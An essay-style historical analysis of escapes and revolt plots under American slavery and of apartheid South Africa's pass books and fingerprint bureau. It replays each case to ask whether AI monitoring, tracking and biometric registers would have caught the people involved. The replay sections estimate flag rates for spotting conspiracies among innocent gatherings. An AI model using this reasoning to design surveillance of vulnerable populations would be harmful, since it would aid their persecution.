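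The men knew little about where they were going. Douglass had never heard of Massachusetts, and knew Canada only as the place where wild geese went at the end of winter. Slaveholders encouraged enslaved people to think that slave territory was endless.

A week before they were due to leave, Douglass wrote each man a pass. It gave the bearer's first name, granted him full liberty to spend the Easter holidays in Baltimore, and carried the initials W.H. and the location, but it had no physical description. The men agreed to show the passes only if every other answer failed, and rehearsed how they would behave if someone stopped them.

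Nobody ever checked the passes Frederick had written. On the Saturday morning, constables arrived at Freeland's farm with William Hamilton, a neighbour, who suggested searching for the passes. Only someone in the group, or someone told by one of them, could have known about those. Auld later admitted he had a single witness, whom he refused to name. Suspicion pointed to Sandy Jenkins, who had pulled out of the plan, but the others were too fond of him to believe he had betrayed them.

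The passes were now the best evidence against the men carrying them. While Henry Harris fought the constables, Douglass threw his own pass into the kitchen fire. On the road to jail, Harris asked what to do with his, and Douglass told him to eat it with his biscuit. The others ate theirs too. Without the passes, the case rested on the informer, and Auld seemed to doubt the story.

After Easter the owners took four of the men home without whipping them and left Douglass in jail. By his account, each recruit would have sold for $1,000 locally and perhaps $1,500 in New Orleans, so selling them was a real option. The owners seem to have decided that the group was harmless without its instigator, so they kept the other men's labour and removed only Douglass, who in Granovetter's model had the lowest threshold.

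Freeland may have suspected something before the informer spoke. Douglass thought slaveholders were skilled at noticing unusual moods, and he feared that his face would give him away. But slaveholders also whipped enslaved people on suspicion alone, and some of those people confessed to things they hadn't done. A false confession makes a mistaken suspicion look correct, so it is hard for the controller to learn from the mistake.

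### The borrowed sailor's papers, 1838

Two years later Douglass was working in a Baltimore shipyard. Maryland required free Black people to carry free papers, which listed the holder's name, age, colour, height, build and scars. They had to renew these often and pay a fee each time. The description identified the holder better than a pass did, but it could fit more than one man. A runaway who matched it well enough could borrow or hire the papers, travel to a free state and post them back. The lender risked his own freedom if the papers never came back or the runaway was caught with them.

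Douglass did not resemble any of his free acquaintances closely enough to use their papers, so a sailor friend lent him a seaman's protection, a certificate with an American eagle at the top. It described a much darker man. Douglass kept the method secret until 1881, when he explained it in a magazine article reprinted in *Collected Articles of Frederick Douglass* (1994). While slavery lasted, he wrote, publishing it would have endangered his helpers and closed the route to others.

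Douglass planned to avoid anyone who had time to read his papers closely. A ticket clerk would have examined him carefully, so he had a cab driver bring his bags to the train just as it was leaving, and he jumped aboard. He wore a red shirt, a tarpaulin hat and a loosely tied cravat, and he had learned enough sailors' talk in the shipyards to pass as a sailor. The conductor had been brusque with the other Black passengers but was friendly to him, and asked for his free papers. Douglass said that he never took them to sea but had a paper with the American eagle on it. The conductor glanced at it and took the fare.

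After that, people who knew Douglass by sight were a greater danger. On the ferry across the Susquehanna, a deckhand he knew asked where he was going and when he was coming back. At the next stop, a captain whose ship he had worked on a few days earlier sat at the window of a train opposite his but didn't look up. A German blacksmith stared at him, and Douglass believed the man recognised him and chose to say nothing. He reached New York less than 24 hours after leaving Baltimore.

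Frederick Douglass was still in danger when he reached New York. A fugitive he had known in Baltimore, now calling himself William Dixon, warned him that slave-catchers paid Black informers and watched the wharves and boarding houses. The son of Dixon's owner had already tried to recapture Dixon, but failed because he couldn't prove Dixon's identity.

### Buying papers and living as free

Most runaways never reached New York. *Seeking Freedom in the Midst of Slavery* (Pargas, 2018) describes how many went to Southern cities and passed as free, often to stay near their families. In April 1825, Moses Hutcherson left southern Maryland for Pennsylvania with forged free papers in the name of John Henry, but was caught just north of Baltimore. A month after his owner brought him back, he ran to Washington, where slavery was legal, changed his name again, and worked in taverns and boarding houses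 with the help of free Black residents.

Runaways could buy forged papers or make them. A Virginian named Ben fled to Washington with his three daughters, and his owner suspected him of copying a free man's papers and stamping them with a stolen county seal. Others relied on nobody asking for their papers. A runaway named George hired himself out as a cook on a schooner in Richmond and was found out only when the captain wanted to see his free papers before sailing.

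The best description of the trade in false papers comes from New Orleans, where most buyers were free. Louisiana barred free Black people from other states, yet thousands came each winter, when the cotton and sugar arrived and dock wages were the highest in the country. In *The Other "Undocumented" Workers* (64 Parishes, 2023), the historian John Bardes describes how the barber James Thomas bought false residency papers there. Thomas recalled that anyone could find a set for $25. Some buyers took over a dead man's baptism papers. Thomas joked about how many others bought documents giving them a white mother, since the law passed a mother's race to her children.

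Police sometimes caught people using false papers. In 1841 they arrested a steamboat worker who looked no older than 25 but carried papers dated 1804. In 1859 they caught a saloon keeper who had paid $60 for a forged certificate, at a time when labourers often earned a dollar a day. The forger had taken the genuine papers of Lorenzo Dow, who had died the year before, and removed the ink with chemicals.

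Poorer migrants bought forged slave passes and pretended to be enslaved. This could be safer for a free man looking for work, because police paid less attention to people whose owners had apparently hired them out. In 1856 Louisiana's attorney general complained of whole gangs of free men working on the levee under such passes.

According to *Early undocumented workers* (2019), owners asked Richmond's police between 1834 and 1844 to look out for 935 runaways they believed were in the city. The police recorded 74 as caught and 14 as having gone back, which leaves 847, or 91%, unaccounted for. Some of those were never in Richmond, and others may have returned without anyone telling the police. New Orleans had more arrests of suspected runaways, with 913 in 15 months of 1858 and 1859, or about two a day.

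Cities had laws requiring papers and badges but enforced them poorly. Employers on the docks and building sites wanted cheap labour at short notice and did not look closely at who supplied it. Some knew they were hiring people illegally and probably used this to pay them less. The police were also expected to keep business running, and it could not run without these workers. A missing enslaved carpenter was a loss to his owner but cheap labour for whoever hired him, and the slaveholding class never settled whose interests to protect.

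### Replaying the escapes

The power to read messages would have done little against the canoe plan, because the men made it in conversation, at night and on Sundays, and nobody sent the passes anywhere. Monitoring that included microphones in the cabins would have exposed the plan weeks earlier. The men had code words for important things, but a transcript of their earlier talks would probably have revealed their meaning. In the end, an informer told the owners about the plan in time to stop the escape.

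Authentication would have exposed only one of Douglass's two sets of papers. The sailor's certificate was genuine but belonged to another man, so a face check on the train would have ended the second journey. The forged passes named the people carrying them, so the same check on Henry Harris would only have confirmed that he was Henry Harris. To expose his pass, a patrol would also have needed an up-to-date record of every permission his owner had given. Owners would have had to log each errand, which is easy with a phone but still depends on busy people doing it. If they forgot, patrols would stop people who had permission, and the owners would soon want the rule relaxed.

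Tracking alone would have been enough to stop the canoe. The 70-mile trip would have taken more than 23 hours at three miles an hour, and Douglass already feared the fast sailing boats of St. Michael's. Tracking might not have stopped his escape by train. It would have shown him leaving Baltimore, but someone still had to stop him within a day, and the first American telegraph line between cities opened only in 1844. If nothing but tracking had changed, he might have reached Philadelphia ahead of the news. If modern communications had also existed, the conductor would have had the alert before Douglass reached the first ferry.

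AI monitoring of letters would have mattered once Douglass reached New York. He wrote to a friend soon after arriving, and his fiancée came from Baltimore when he sent for her. Any letters between them could have revealed his hiding place. A runaway who mailed borrowed papers back would also have exposed the lender. Exposing lenders may matter more than catching one fugitive, since the whole practice depended on lenders believing they would get away with it.

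Under AI monitoring, runaways in the cities would have been worse off than Douglass, because they had to pass as free every day for years rather than once on a train. If an employer checked faces at the dock gate, a single check would have been enough to find a runaway whose owner had registered him. Tracking would have found him without the employer's help and shown who was hiring him.

An automatic check also has no equivalent of the blacksmith who kept quiet. A camera that matched Douglass's face would have sent an alert whether or not anyone nearby felt sorry for him.

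### What a biometric register would miss

A fingerprint or a face can match a man to his entry in a register, but it cannot show whether the entry is correct. Slaveholders would have had trouble compiling an accurate register. Many free Black people had lost their papers or could not afford them. Owners in South Carolina kept freeing people without the legislative approval that the law had required since 1820, and in 1850 only two people in the state were officially freed. An official who treated everyone without papers as a runaway would have jailed many free workers.

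An official registering someone as free sometimes had to take somebody's word, as a Richmond court did in 1850 with Maria Cole. Cole had lived in the city for ten years when she asked to register as free. Five white residents vouched for her character and said she was the woman listed in a neighbouring county's register of 1841, and the court agreed. It is still unclear whether she was born free, had been freed illegally or had run away. If she was a runaway, a biometric register would have made her safer, because every later check would have confirmed the false entry.

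This kind of *false enrolment* works best while a register is new. Once an owner had registered someone as enslaved, a search for duplicates would probably expose a later attempt to enrol as free. The South had about four million enslaved people in 1860, a third of the number of portraits in NIST's search tests. But no scan would have tested an applicant's claim to have a white mother, since that claim was about his family rather than his body.

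People would have bribed clerks instead of paying forgers, because chemicals that lift ink from a certificate cannot alter a central record. A clerk who could change that record would be worth much more than $60. But his changes would leave a trail, and a controller could look for clerks who registered unusual numbers of people on the word of the same few witnesses. Such checks would raise the price of a bribe and deter some clerks. They would not stop an owner from quietly giving someone permanent permission to travel, because the system would have to accept permissions from owners.

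Registers could also have given free people some protection. Douglass wrote of ruffians who demanded a free man's papers, tore them up and sold him into slavery. A central record would have survived, but it would have protected him only if the officials who held it honoured it.

Escape across a border would have been harder but still possible. Dixon stayed free in New York because his pursuer could not prove who he was, and a fingerprint taken in Baltimore would have proved it. The Saturday Evening Post's *Slave Patrols Didn’t Just Oppress Enslaved People* describes how officials could press Northern whites into hunting fugitives after the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. A register kept in the South would therefore have been useful across the free states. The same fingerprint would have identified a fugitive in Canada, but an owner would also have needed a government willing to hand that person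 over. The runaway would have had difficulty reaching Canada, since tracking would have covered every mile on the Southern side.

Dock employers would still have wanted cheap workers, and police could have gone on ignoring runaways even with a list of their addresses. But tracking would have removed much of the risk owners took in letting enslaved people travel. A slaveholder who could see where a hired-out carpenter worked and slept each night could have sent more carpenters to the city, and collected their wages, without relying on a pass to get them back.

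## The slave South: spoken news, secret meetings and revolts

Enslaved people who travelled for work carried news as well as goods. Egerton explained in *Gabriel's Conspiracy and the Election of 1800* (1990) that Black boatmen on Virginia's James River had long moved information and runaways along with merchants' cargo. Wagoners did much the same by road, and domestic servants heard what their owners said at dinner. Julius Scott's *The Common Wind* follows the sailors and traders who spread news between Caribbean ports about the revolution in which enslaved people overthrew French rule in Haiti. In Charleston, people from the plantations regularly came to town to sell food, and Spady thinks in *Power and Confession* (2011) that the markets were probably a communications hub.

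A few readers could inform many listeners. In 1800 Richmond's Federalist newspapers claimed that Thomas Jefferson's party would free the slaves if it won the election. The editors meant to frighten white voters, but enslaved craftsmen could hear the claim too, because they worked beside white craftsmen who talked politics all day. *To Read or Not to Read* (Ortiz, 2022), citing the historian Steven Hahn, notes that enslaved people who fled to the Union army during the Civil War relied on news of the war, some of which they got by reading.

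Nobody could check spoken news. In 1822 an enslaved man in Charleston, Joe LaRoche, testified that a friend had told him the legislature had freed the slaves and local whites were preventing it. No such law existed. Hahn treats such rumours as a form of political talk. Repeating one was also a fairly safe way to find out what somebody thought, since the speaker could watch the listener's reaction without proposing anything.

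### Hush harbors

Enslaved people also held their own religious meetings in hidden places called hush harbors, usually in the woods. They went after dark, when they had finished their work, and often stayed late into the night. Owners provided approved preaching, but one former slave recalled a white preacher who told them to obey the master and not steal his turkeys. In the hush harbors, preachers the worshippers had chosen talked about equality and freedom.

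A patrol that found such a meeting could whip everyone there, so worshippers relied on distance, darkness and quiet. John Hunter, a former slave from Arkansas, said they went to a house only they knew about and turned iron pots face up so that the owner could not hear them. Others prayed in whispers. A pot can't absorb much sound, so distance probably protected them more, and the custom may have had a religious meaning. Most of these descriptions come from interviews in the 1930s, about seventy years after slavery ended.

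Hush harbors could create common knowledge, since everybody there could see who else had risked a whipping to come. Someone who came for years without telling the owner had also shown he could keep a secret. That would have helped anyone planning a revolt, though most people went to worship.

### Songs with two meanings

There is little evidence for the popular story that songs gave runaways coded directions to the North. The best-known example is "Follow the Drinkin' Gourd", whose verses are said to describe a route from Mobile, Alabama, up the Tombigbee River and on to the Ohio. The gourd is the Big Dipper, a group of stars that points to the North Star. Nobody has found a record of the song from the time of slavery. A folklorist published it in 1928, along with a great-uncle's story that a peg-legged sailor had taught it to slaves.

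Historians accept that songs could have double meanings. Frederick Douglass wrote that when he and his friends sang of Canaan, they meant the North. He later said the singing was one of the silly things that had probably made their owner suspicious. Harriet Tubman, who led many people out of Maryland, told her biographer that she used two songs to signal to fugitives. The singer and listeners agree beforehand what such a signal means, and the song itself contains no directions, so a controller with a perfect recording would hear only a hymn unless it had also heard them agree.

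### Three plots

The three best-known plots in the nineteenth-century South differed greatly in how many people the leaders told.

| | Gabriel, Richmond, 1800 | Denmark Vesey, Charleston, 1822 | Nat Turner, Southampton County, Virginia, 1831 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved beforehand | Hundreds | Disputed | Five to seven |
| How leaders reached them | Travelling craftsmen, boatmen, a mail carrier, open meetings | Talk in town, family ties to the country | Turner told men he trusted |
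| What they wrote down | Lists of names, passes, some letters | A list of names, according to an informer | Very little |
| How long it stayed secret | About five months | Part of a spring | Six months |
| What ended it | Informers and a storm | Informers | Armed whites, two days after it began |

#### Gabriel

Gabriel was a 24-year-old blacksmith who could read and write. He belonged to Thomas Henry Prosser, whose plantation lay six miles outside Richmond, but he spent several days a month working in the town. He planned to seize the capitol and its guns, take Governor James Monroe hostage and bargain for freedom. From the spring of 1800 he recruited other hired-out men, especially those who lived away from their owners. Early recruiters asked men whether they would join a society of freemasons to fight for their freedom. They avoided anyone close to an owner and anyone who spent most of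 his time in the country.

The recruiters' jobs let them travel. Sam Byrd Jr. hired himself out for most of the summer so he could recruit in Petersburg, 25 miles south, and as far away as Charlottesville. He enlisted a Black mail carrier as a regular courier between Charlottesville and Richmond. Jacob, who captained a ship between Petersburg and Norfolk, took the news downriver. By the end of July, people in at least six Virginia towns knew about the plot.

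Gabriel still needed more men, so he looked for them on the farms. His supporters met where owners expected people to gather. A witness in the Virginia Center for Digital History's *Compilation and Summary of Virginia State Papers Relating to Gabriel's Rebellion* said they planned the revolt at barbecues and fish feasts and while pretending to attend preaching. One conspirator gave sixpence towards drinks for possible recruits, according to testimony from the Library of Virginia.

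On August 10, after a child's funeral, Gabriel invited the men to drink grog at a spring. He explained the plan and told everyone who would join to stand up. One man asked how many had already enlisted, and Byrd said 500, which Egerton thinks was an exaggeration. The men signed a paper with their names or marks and elected Gabriel leader. In the terms of the threshold model, the man who asked wanted to know whether enough others had joined for him to join too. Having recruits stand up showed everyone there at once how many others would join, but it also meant that everyone could name them.

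Nobody knows how many men would have fought for Gabriel. In Encyclopedia Virginia's *Testimony in the Trial of Gabriel (October 6, 1800)*, a witness said Gabriel claimed nearly 10,000 men, but the numbers he gave for each place add up to about 2,100. The plan he described at the spring assigned tasks to 250 men. That might have been enough, because a journalist estimated that Richmond could muster 400 or 500 men, no more than 30 of them with muskets.

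The attack was due on Saturday, August 30. That day two enslaved men, Pharaoh and Tom, told their owner, Mosby Sheppard, about the plan, and he rode to warn Governor Monroe. A man in Petersburg told his owner at about the same time. Then a storm washed out the bridges, and the rebels couldn't assemble. Monroe had written to Jefferson about fears of a revolt as early as April, so the informers added a leader's name and a date.

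The written lists later harmed the conspirators. Ben Woolfolk, a minor recruiter, agreed to testify in return for a pardon and named Richmond men he had seen on Byrd's list. Jacob kept his lists because he hoped the revolt might still happen, and the authorities seized them when they captured him. Virginia hanged Gabriel and 25 others, and the legislature then restricted the education, movement and hiring out of enslaved people, according to *Gabriel's Conspiracy* (University of Virginia Press).

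#### Denmark Vesey

Denmark Vesey was a carpenter in Charleston who had bought his freedom with lottery winnings. According to the court that sentenced him to hang, he planned to seize the city's weapons, burn the town and sail to Haiti with thousands of followers. That account depends heavily on testimony from prisoners trying to avoid execution.

The first informer, Peter Prioleau, had not joined the plot. William Paul told him in a public place that a rising was coming and offered to take him to someone who kept a list of names. In the 1822 account reproduced by Project Gutenberg, Prioleau says he left at once in case anyone saw them together. He then asked a free Black friend for advice, and the friend urged him to report what he had heard.

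Weeks later Rolla Bennett, who belonged to the governor of South Carolina, hinted at the plan to George Wilson in coded language. Wilson understood him, wept and begged him to give it up. Wilson then went to his owner with LaRoche, whom Bennett had also tried to recruit. The court had 35 men hanged, and the authorities sent 38 others out of the state.

In 2001 the historian Michael Johnson argued that there had been no slave conspiracy. In his view, white officials frightened prisoners into accusing others, held them together so that their stories would match, and altered the records. Some powerful whites had objected at the time. According to *Foreshadowing Vesey*, a Supreme Court justice warned of a miscarriage of justice, and the governor complained that the accused could not hear the testimony against them. The Nation's *Denmark Vesey* reports that the court then arrested 82 more suspects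 and ordered 29 more executions.

Paquette (2002) and other historians rejected Johnson's conclusion, partly because some of the condemned confessed after their convictions. A condemned man may still hope for a reprieve, so I would not rely too heavily on those confessions.

Spady finds better evidence in the earliest reports. Nobody had arrested Wilson or LaRoche when they came forward, and LaRoche put himself at risk by telling the court when he would have joined. The governor stood to lose Bennett, a valuable servant, and had hired a lawyer for him, yet he accepted that Bennett was guilty.

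This is good evidence that some men were planning an uprising and inviting others to join. It is much weaker evidence of how many had agreed or who led them. Spady himself set aside the early statements that named Vesey, because they met Johnson's criteria for doubt. In Charleston City Paper's *A new book argues Denmark Vesey was not the sole leader* (2025), he argues that the court settled on Vesey too soon and that credible testimony also implicated three other organisers.

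The early testimony also shows how the plan could spread to the countryside. LaRoche had once been married to Bennett's wife, Amaretta, whose brother lived on a plantation twelve miles away. Bennett wanted LaRoche to recruit there because LaRoche knew the people better than he did.

#### Nat Turner

Nat Turner, a field hand and preacher, told four men about his plan for a revolt in February 1831. Breen writes in *Nat Turner's Revolt* that the men came from nearby farms and met in the woods on a Sunday. They collected no weapons because they planned to take them from the people they killed. They first set the revolt for July 4, but Turner fell ill. On August 21 the group met again for a dinner of pork and brandy. According to an 1861 account on The Nat Turner Project, nobody would have taken such a cheap feast for the end of a six-month conspiracy.

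The revolt began that night and took the county's whites completely by surprise. By the middle of the next day the rebels had killed nearly 60 whites, and many others had fled. The rebels numbered 40 to 60 by most estimates. They lost their first fight that afternoon, and by Tuesday morning whites had scattered the main force. Turner hid near where he had started the revolt for two months before a farmer caught him.

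Most of the county's enslaved people did not join the revolt, and some took up arms for their owners. Turner had kept the plan secret by telling almost nobody, so potential supporters had only hours to decide and little idea what their neighbours would do.

### Why large plots leaked

Every recruiter had to reveal part of the plan before he knew whether the listener would join. If each person he tells has the same small chance, p, of informing, and each decides independently, the chance that the secret survives after n people hear it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

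| People told | Secret survives if 1 in 100 informs | Secret survives if 1 in 1,000 informs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Choosing recruits carefully lowers p, the chance that any one person gives the secret away, and Gabriel's men at first recruited only hired-out craftsmen. If they told 200 such men, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away, the secret had an 82% chance of surviving. Telling another 100 people, each with a 1 in 100 chance, would cut that to 30%. Gabriel feared this added risk when he began recruiting on the farms, and Pharaoh had long lived on one.

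Both sides tried to change how likely people were to inform. Virginia freed Pharaoh and Tom as a reward for informing. Gabriel's supporters chased two men who had threatened to tell, meaning to kill them, but let them go when they denied it. College of Charleston's *Court Proceedings and Testimony regarding the Denmark Vesey Rebellion* (2014) includes a witness who had heard that William Paul was in great danger because he had testified. Threats would not stop an AI monitoring system from reporting a plot, and it could do so before the day of the attack.

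### Replaying the plots

Reading written messages would have exposed part of Gabriel's network. A newspaper reported that officials had captured letters from Philadelphia, Norfolk and Petersburg, and one surviving letter tells a contact to keep still until Gabriel comes. It would have missed the lists of names, because the leaders carried them instead of sending them, though lists kept on a phone would have been easy to find. In the other two plots, it would have caught almost nothing that we know of.

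Listening would have caught far more. Gabriel's supporters called the revolt "the business", but a model comparing hundreds of conversations would soon have linked that phrase to talk of swords. Wilson understood Bennett's hints at once, so a language model would probably have detected their meaning too. With microphones in the taverns and workshops, a small circle would have been little safer than a large one, since a single recruiting conversation could give either away. Turner's men, though, talked in the woods, where a microphone could have picked them up only if one of them had carried it there.

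Authentication would have done little before the revolts began. Byrd travelled under his own name with a real reason to be away, Vesey was legally free, and Turner's men lived in the same neighbourhood. But one of Gabriel's recruits wrote his own passes, which a register of permissions would have exposed. Face checks would have mattered more afterwards, when Gabriel escaped to Norfolk by boat.

Tracking would have shown Byrd visiting town after town when he was supposed to be working, and it would have connected the recruiters to the people they met. On the evening of the planned attack, witnesses saw Black people leaving Richmond, although on a Saturday night they normally came in. Tracking would have flagged that reversal within minutes, but the informers had already revealed the plan by then.

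Tracking would have mattered most against Turner once the killing started. A group of men going from farm to farm at night would have stood out, and an alert could have reached the next house before they did. Turner hid for two months, but with tracking he would probably have been found within hours. Tracking might also have stopped him earlier if a Sunday meeting in the woods had looked suspicious on a map.

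### Telling a plot from a prayer meeting

Suppose a county has 5,000 enslaved adults, and each week a tenth of them attend an unsupervised gathering of about ten people. That makes 50 gatherings a week, or 1,300 in the six months Turner's plot lasted. If his circle had met every week, its 26 meetings would have been about 2% of the total.

The controller could narrow down the flagged gatherings by looking at who came. Worship drew women and children as well as men, and courting couples met in pairs. Turner's circle consisted of men from several farms, but so did groups that met to drink, gamble or hunt. If one in ten innocent gatherings fit that description, 130 would remain flagged alongside Turner's 26, and about 17% of the flags would be right. Most flags would still be wrong, but there would be only six a week, few enough for a patrol to visit every gathering. At Turner's, the patrol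 would have found a few men sharing some brandy, and would have had to overhear them to learn more.

Gabriel's meetings would have been harder to pick out. The men at the spring had come from a funeral, so tracking would have shown mourners staying for a drink. The Charleston plotters had family and market business that explained their visits. LaRoche's meals with Bennett and Amaretta would have looked like ordinary family meals, which they probably often were.

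Slaveholders could also have used tracking to break up every gathering, whatever its purpose. They already whipped people for being in the wrong place. But many enslaved people had husbands, wives or parents on other farms, and owners allowed visits partly because people who could see their families were less likely to run away. Stopping every visit would have made enslaved people somewhat less cooperative and possibly led more of them to run away, although tracking would have made them much easier to catch.

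Full recordings from Charleston would probably have settled the argument over whether Vesey planned a revolt, but they might not have saved the men on trial. A court determined to find a conspiracy could have searched months of private conversation among thousands of enslaved people, and it would certainly have found some who said they wanted to burn the city down.

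## South Africa: pass books and a national fingerprint register

In the 1950s South Africa tried to build a register of every African adult's fingerprints for checking passes. Slave patrols had no such register. The National Party had come to power in 1948 with a programme of apartheid, or racial separation, and held that Africans should be in the towns only while white employers needed their labour.

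The new government inherited a complicated set of pass laws. A man who wanted to work in Johannesburg had to show a tax receipt and an identification pass to get a travelling pass. Once there, he had 24 hours to apply for a six-day permit to look for work, according to a description published by The National Archives in Britain. By 1951 Africans had to deal with 28 different documents and forms.

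The Natives (Abolition of Passes and Co-ordination of Documents) Act replaced existing passes with a single reference book. The final report of the TRC, South Africa's truth commission, dates the Act to July 1952. Despite the law's name, the book was a pass, and Africans called it the dompas, or "stupid pass". It recorded the holder's employers, tax payments, medical examinations, and permission to enter a town and look for work there. An authorised officer could demand it at any time. Anyone without a permit had to leave a city within 72 hours, according to SABC's *Special Report Transcript Episode 33*.

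### One person, one book

A. J. Turton, an official in the Native Affairs Department, designed the scheme and presented it to his new minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, as a way to save money on clerks. A central bureau in Pretoria would keep a card for each person, in cabinets of 60,000 cards, with one clerk per cabinet. The police would send in the numbers or fingerprints of people they wanted, and the clerks would look up where those people were. Keith Breckenridge tells this story from the department's files in *Biometric State* (2014), in a chapter that grew out of the article *Verwoerd's Bureau of Proof* (2005).

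Turton mentioned fingerprints only in the last paragraph of his proposal, but the rest depended on them. Without them, a man whose book restricted him to a farm could throw it away and apply for another under a new number.

To prevent that, the bureau had to file the prints in two ways, as Edwards and Hecht (2010) explain in *History and the Technopolitics of Identity*. One set of files, ordered by identity number, let a clerk check whether the man holding a book was the man who had been given it. Only the second set, sorted by the patterns in the prints, could show whether he already had a book under another number. But a trained person had to classify each new set of prints by eye and compare it with the similar ones already on file.

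### Why the bureau failed

In June 1952, before anyone had received a book, the bureau's chief clerk warned that one person could reliably process no more than 30 sets of prints a day. The bureau had to register about 2.5 million African men and a similar number of women. At that rate, five million sets would take one person about 670 years, working 250 days a year. The clerk asked for 66 experts just to keep up with people turning sixteen. Breckenridge found no sign that Turton or Verwoerd calculated how many would be needed to register everyone else.

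Registration started well. From March 1953, mobile teams visited factories and large employers around Johannesburg and Pretoria, and in seven months they issued pass books to about 400,000 workers. Workers had to pay any overdue tax before they could register, so revenue rose too. The department's senior official boasted that it was getting a sound mechanism for nothing.

By March 1955 the bureau had collected over 1.2 million sets of prints and classified 300,000 of them. It could classify about 300,000 a year, but the teams were registering 61,000 men a month, or 732,000 a year, so the backlog was growing by more than 400,000 sets a year before the teams had started on women. Hiring barely helped, because it took a year to train someone to do a useful amount of work, and only 12 of the 96 trainees hired in 1954 stayed. By mid-1955 the bureau had 130 officials working on prints and could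 classify a thousand sets a day, or about eight per official, a quarter of the rate in the 1952 warning.

Verwoerd wrote in April 1955 that the fingerprint project seemed totally worthless, and ordered the department to go on issuing books anyway.

People could collect several pass books because the bureau had no working search for duplicates. By the end of 1954 it had received 29,000 requests to replace lost, stolen or abandoned books, and its director admitted the next year that some people had been given as many as nine. The police got a list of 2,300 suspicious book numbers in March 1954, but by 1955 the list was growing too fast for them to read.

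Forgers also got around the system. The government's standards laboratory had boiled and steamed samples of the laminated identity card that went into the pass book, and concluded that nobody could alter one. Then police in Johannesburg caught a man who had peeled the laminate off a stack of cards, erased the text and put in new names and photographs. A member of the bureau's fingerprint section also got a card apart with steam. Other people cut out pages with useful stamps and pasted them into books that lacked them. One man, Government Hootman, was convicted of having no pass. He carried a booklet that warned of heavy damages for anyone who got in his way, and he thought it was a pass, but it came from an educational centre that did not exist.

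The bureau's other files were no better. By December 1955 its tax and movement records were nine months behind. Within a few years the police were telling their officers to stop sending it enquiries about missing suspects.

The register improved somewhat. In 1966 the bureau began moving its population records onto computer tape, though the fingerprints stayed on paper in filing drawers until after apartheid. In annual reports cited by Edwards and Hecht, the bureau claimed 100,000 to 200,000 identifications a year from fingerprint searches. Breckenridge's verdict of complete failure therefore fits the 1950s better than the later decades. Still, by the late 1990s the national collection of 40 million sets of prints contained an estimated four to five million duplicates.

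### Arrests without a working register

The police could arrest people without the bureau. Under the old system, an officer had to work out which documents a man should have and question him about them. Now the officer asked for one book and looked for the right stamps. He could arrest a man for leaving his book at home.

Savage (1984), in *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population*, added up the police reports and found more than 17.25 million prosecutions between 1916 and 1982. (Many people were prosecuted more than once.)

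| Period | Average prosecutions a year | Average a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1916–20 | 32,400 | 89 |
| 1936–40 | 150,500 | 412 |
| 1946–50 | 227,000 | 622 |
| 1956–60 | 379,900 | 1,040 |
| 1965–70 | 621,600 | 1,703 |
| 1975–80 | 299,100 | 819 |
| 1980–82 | 193,500 | 530 |

Prosecutions peaked in 1967/8 at 693,661, or 1,900 a day. Papers Past's *Where's Your Pass?*, a news report from 1970, gives the same daily figure for arrests and describes courts jammed with offenders. Savage treats all such figures as rough. At a meeting in 1974, officials agreed to "colour" some of their statistics to make a better impression.

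Some of these arrests were false alarms. From 1972 the government sent arrested people to aid centres, which could release a person who had a valid book but had left it at home. In 1975 the centres received 221,537 people and did not prosecute 121,314 of them, more than half, though officials sent some of those people to rural areas instead.

The full cost of enforcement is hard to express in money. The government taxed Africans specially to pay for administering them, but according to Savage the tax never covered the expense, despite the early boast about a free mechanism. Employers also lost workers to jail. If each prosecution in 1967/8 took only one working day, the total loss equalled a year's labour by nearly 2,800 people, and jail terms would have multiplied that loss.

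Breckenridge thinks the bureau's failure changed the course of apartheid. In May 1959 Verwoerd, by then prime minister, introduced a law to turn the rural reserves into self-governing African territories, known as Bantustans. Other historians attribute this to the end of colonial rule elsewhere in Africa and to African protest. Breckenridge replies that the law came before the crisis of 1960, and suggests that Verwoerd handed the problem of control to weak local rulers because central control had collapsed. The dates rule out the events of 1960 as a cause, but not earlier protests, such as those by women against passes in 1958. The evidence for Verwoerd's motives is circumstantial.

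### Keeping people out and letting workers in

Savage describes the pass laws as an attempt to meet two conflicting needs of whites, who wanted few Africans in the towns for political security but many for cheap labour.

The need for labour sometimes overrode the pass laws. During the Second World War, when industry was booming, the government suspended enforcement in the major cities. *At War with the Pass Laws?* (Shear, 2013) examines this suspension. Prime Minister Jan Smuts said in 1942 that trying to stop Africans moving to the towns was like sweeping back the ocean with a broom.

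Verwoerd's government imposed stricter controls on Africans living in towns. Under a 1952 law, Africans could live permanently in a town only if they had been born there and never left, had worked for one employer for ten years, or had lived there lawfully for fifteen. A man who qualified could have his wife and children join him. In a 1967 circular, the government told officials to move out people who could no longer work, including widows and the elderly.

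The pass book was effective at keeping people in bad jobs. A farm worker whose book was stamped "Farm Labour Tenant" needed the farmer's written consent to leave. In the cities, many African women took work as servants because getting an employer's signature was one of the few ways they could stay. In 1959, for the first time, Johannesburg reported no shortage of domestic servants.

People still went to the cities without permission. In August 1981 the minister responsible said that 85,436 of the 199,600 Africans in greater Cape Town, or 43%, were there illegally, and most observers thought the real number was higher. To explain why they came, Savage reproduces an economist's calculation that someone from the Ciskei, a poor Bantustan, would have more than doubled his income by working illegally in Pietermaritzburg for three months, even if he spent the other nine in jail. The gain was smaller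 for people from the Bantustan nearest Pretoria, whose wages at home were presumably better.

The controls still greatly disrupted migration. In the 1960s, when prosecutions peaked, about 195,000 more Africans left the big cities than moved to them, and the Bantustans gained nearly a million people. The government achieved this through arrests, demolitions and forced removals, even though its fingerprint register barely worked.

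### Refusing in the open

Evasion, such as pasting a false page into a pass book, works while the police don't detect it. Someone who burns her pass book in front of a police station has nothing to hide, and more accurate checks would only confirm who she is. Mass refusal of this kind works, if it does, because there are too many people to punish.

Women were the first to refuse pass books. The government began issuing the books to women in 1956, and on 9 August that year about 20,000 women marched to its headquarters in Pretoria and left petitions for the prime minister. Some women burned their books. The government issued the rest gradually, and from 1959 a woman in a town needed written proof that she was there legally. Each woman then had to decide alone whether to refuse a book and risk her home and job.

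The Pan Africanist Congress, which had split from the African National Congress, called on everyone to leave their pass books at home on 21 March 1960, go to a police station and ask to be arrested. At Sharpeville, a township south of Johannesburg, police fired on the crowd, killing 69 people according to Overcoming Apartheid. Protests spread, and within days the police stopped making pass arrests, though they resumed them in April. The government declared a state of emergency, banned both organisations and detained some 20,000 people.

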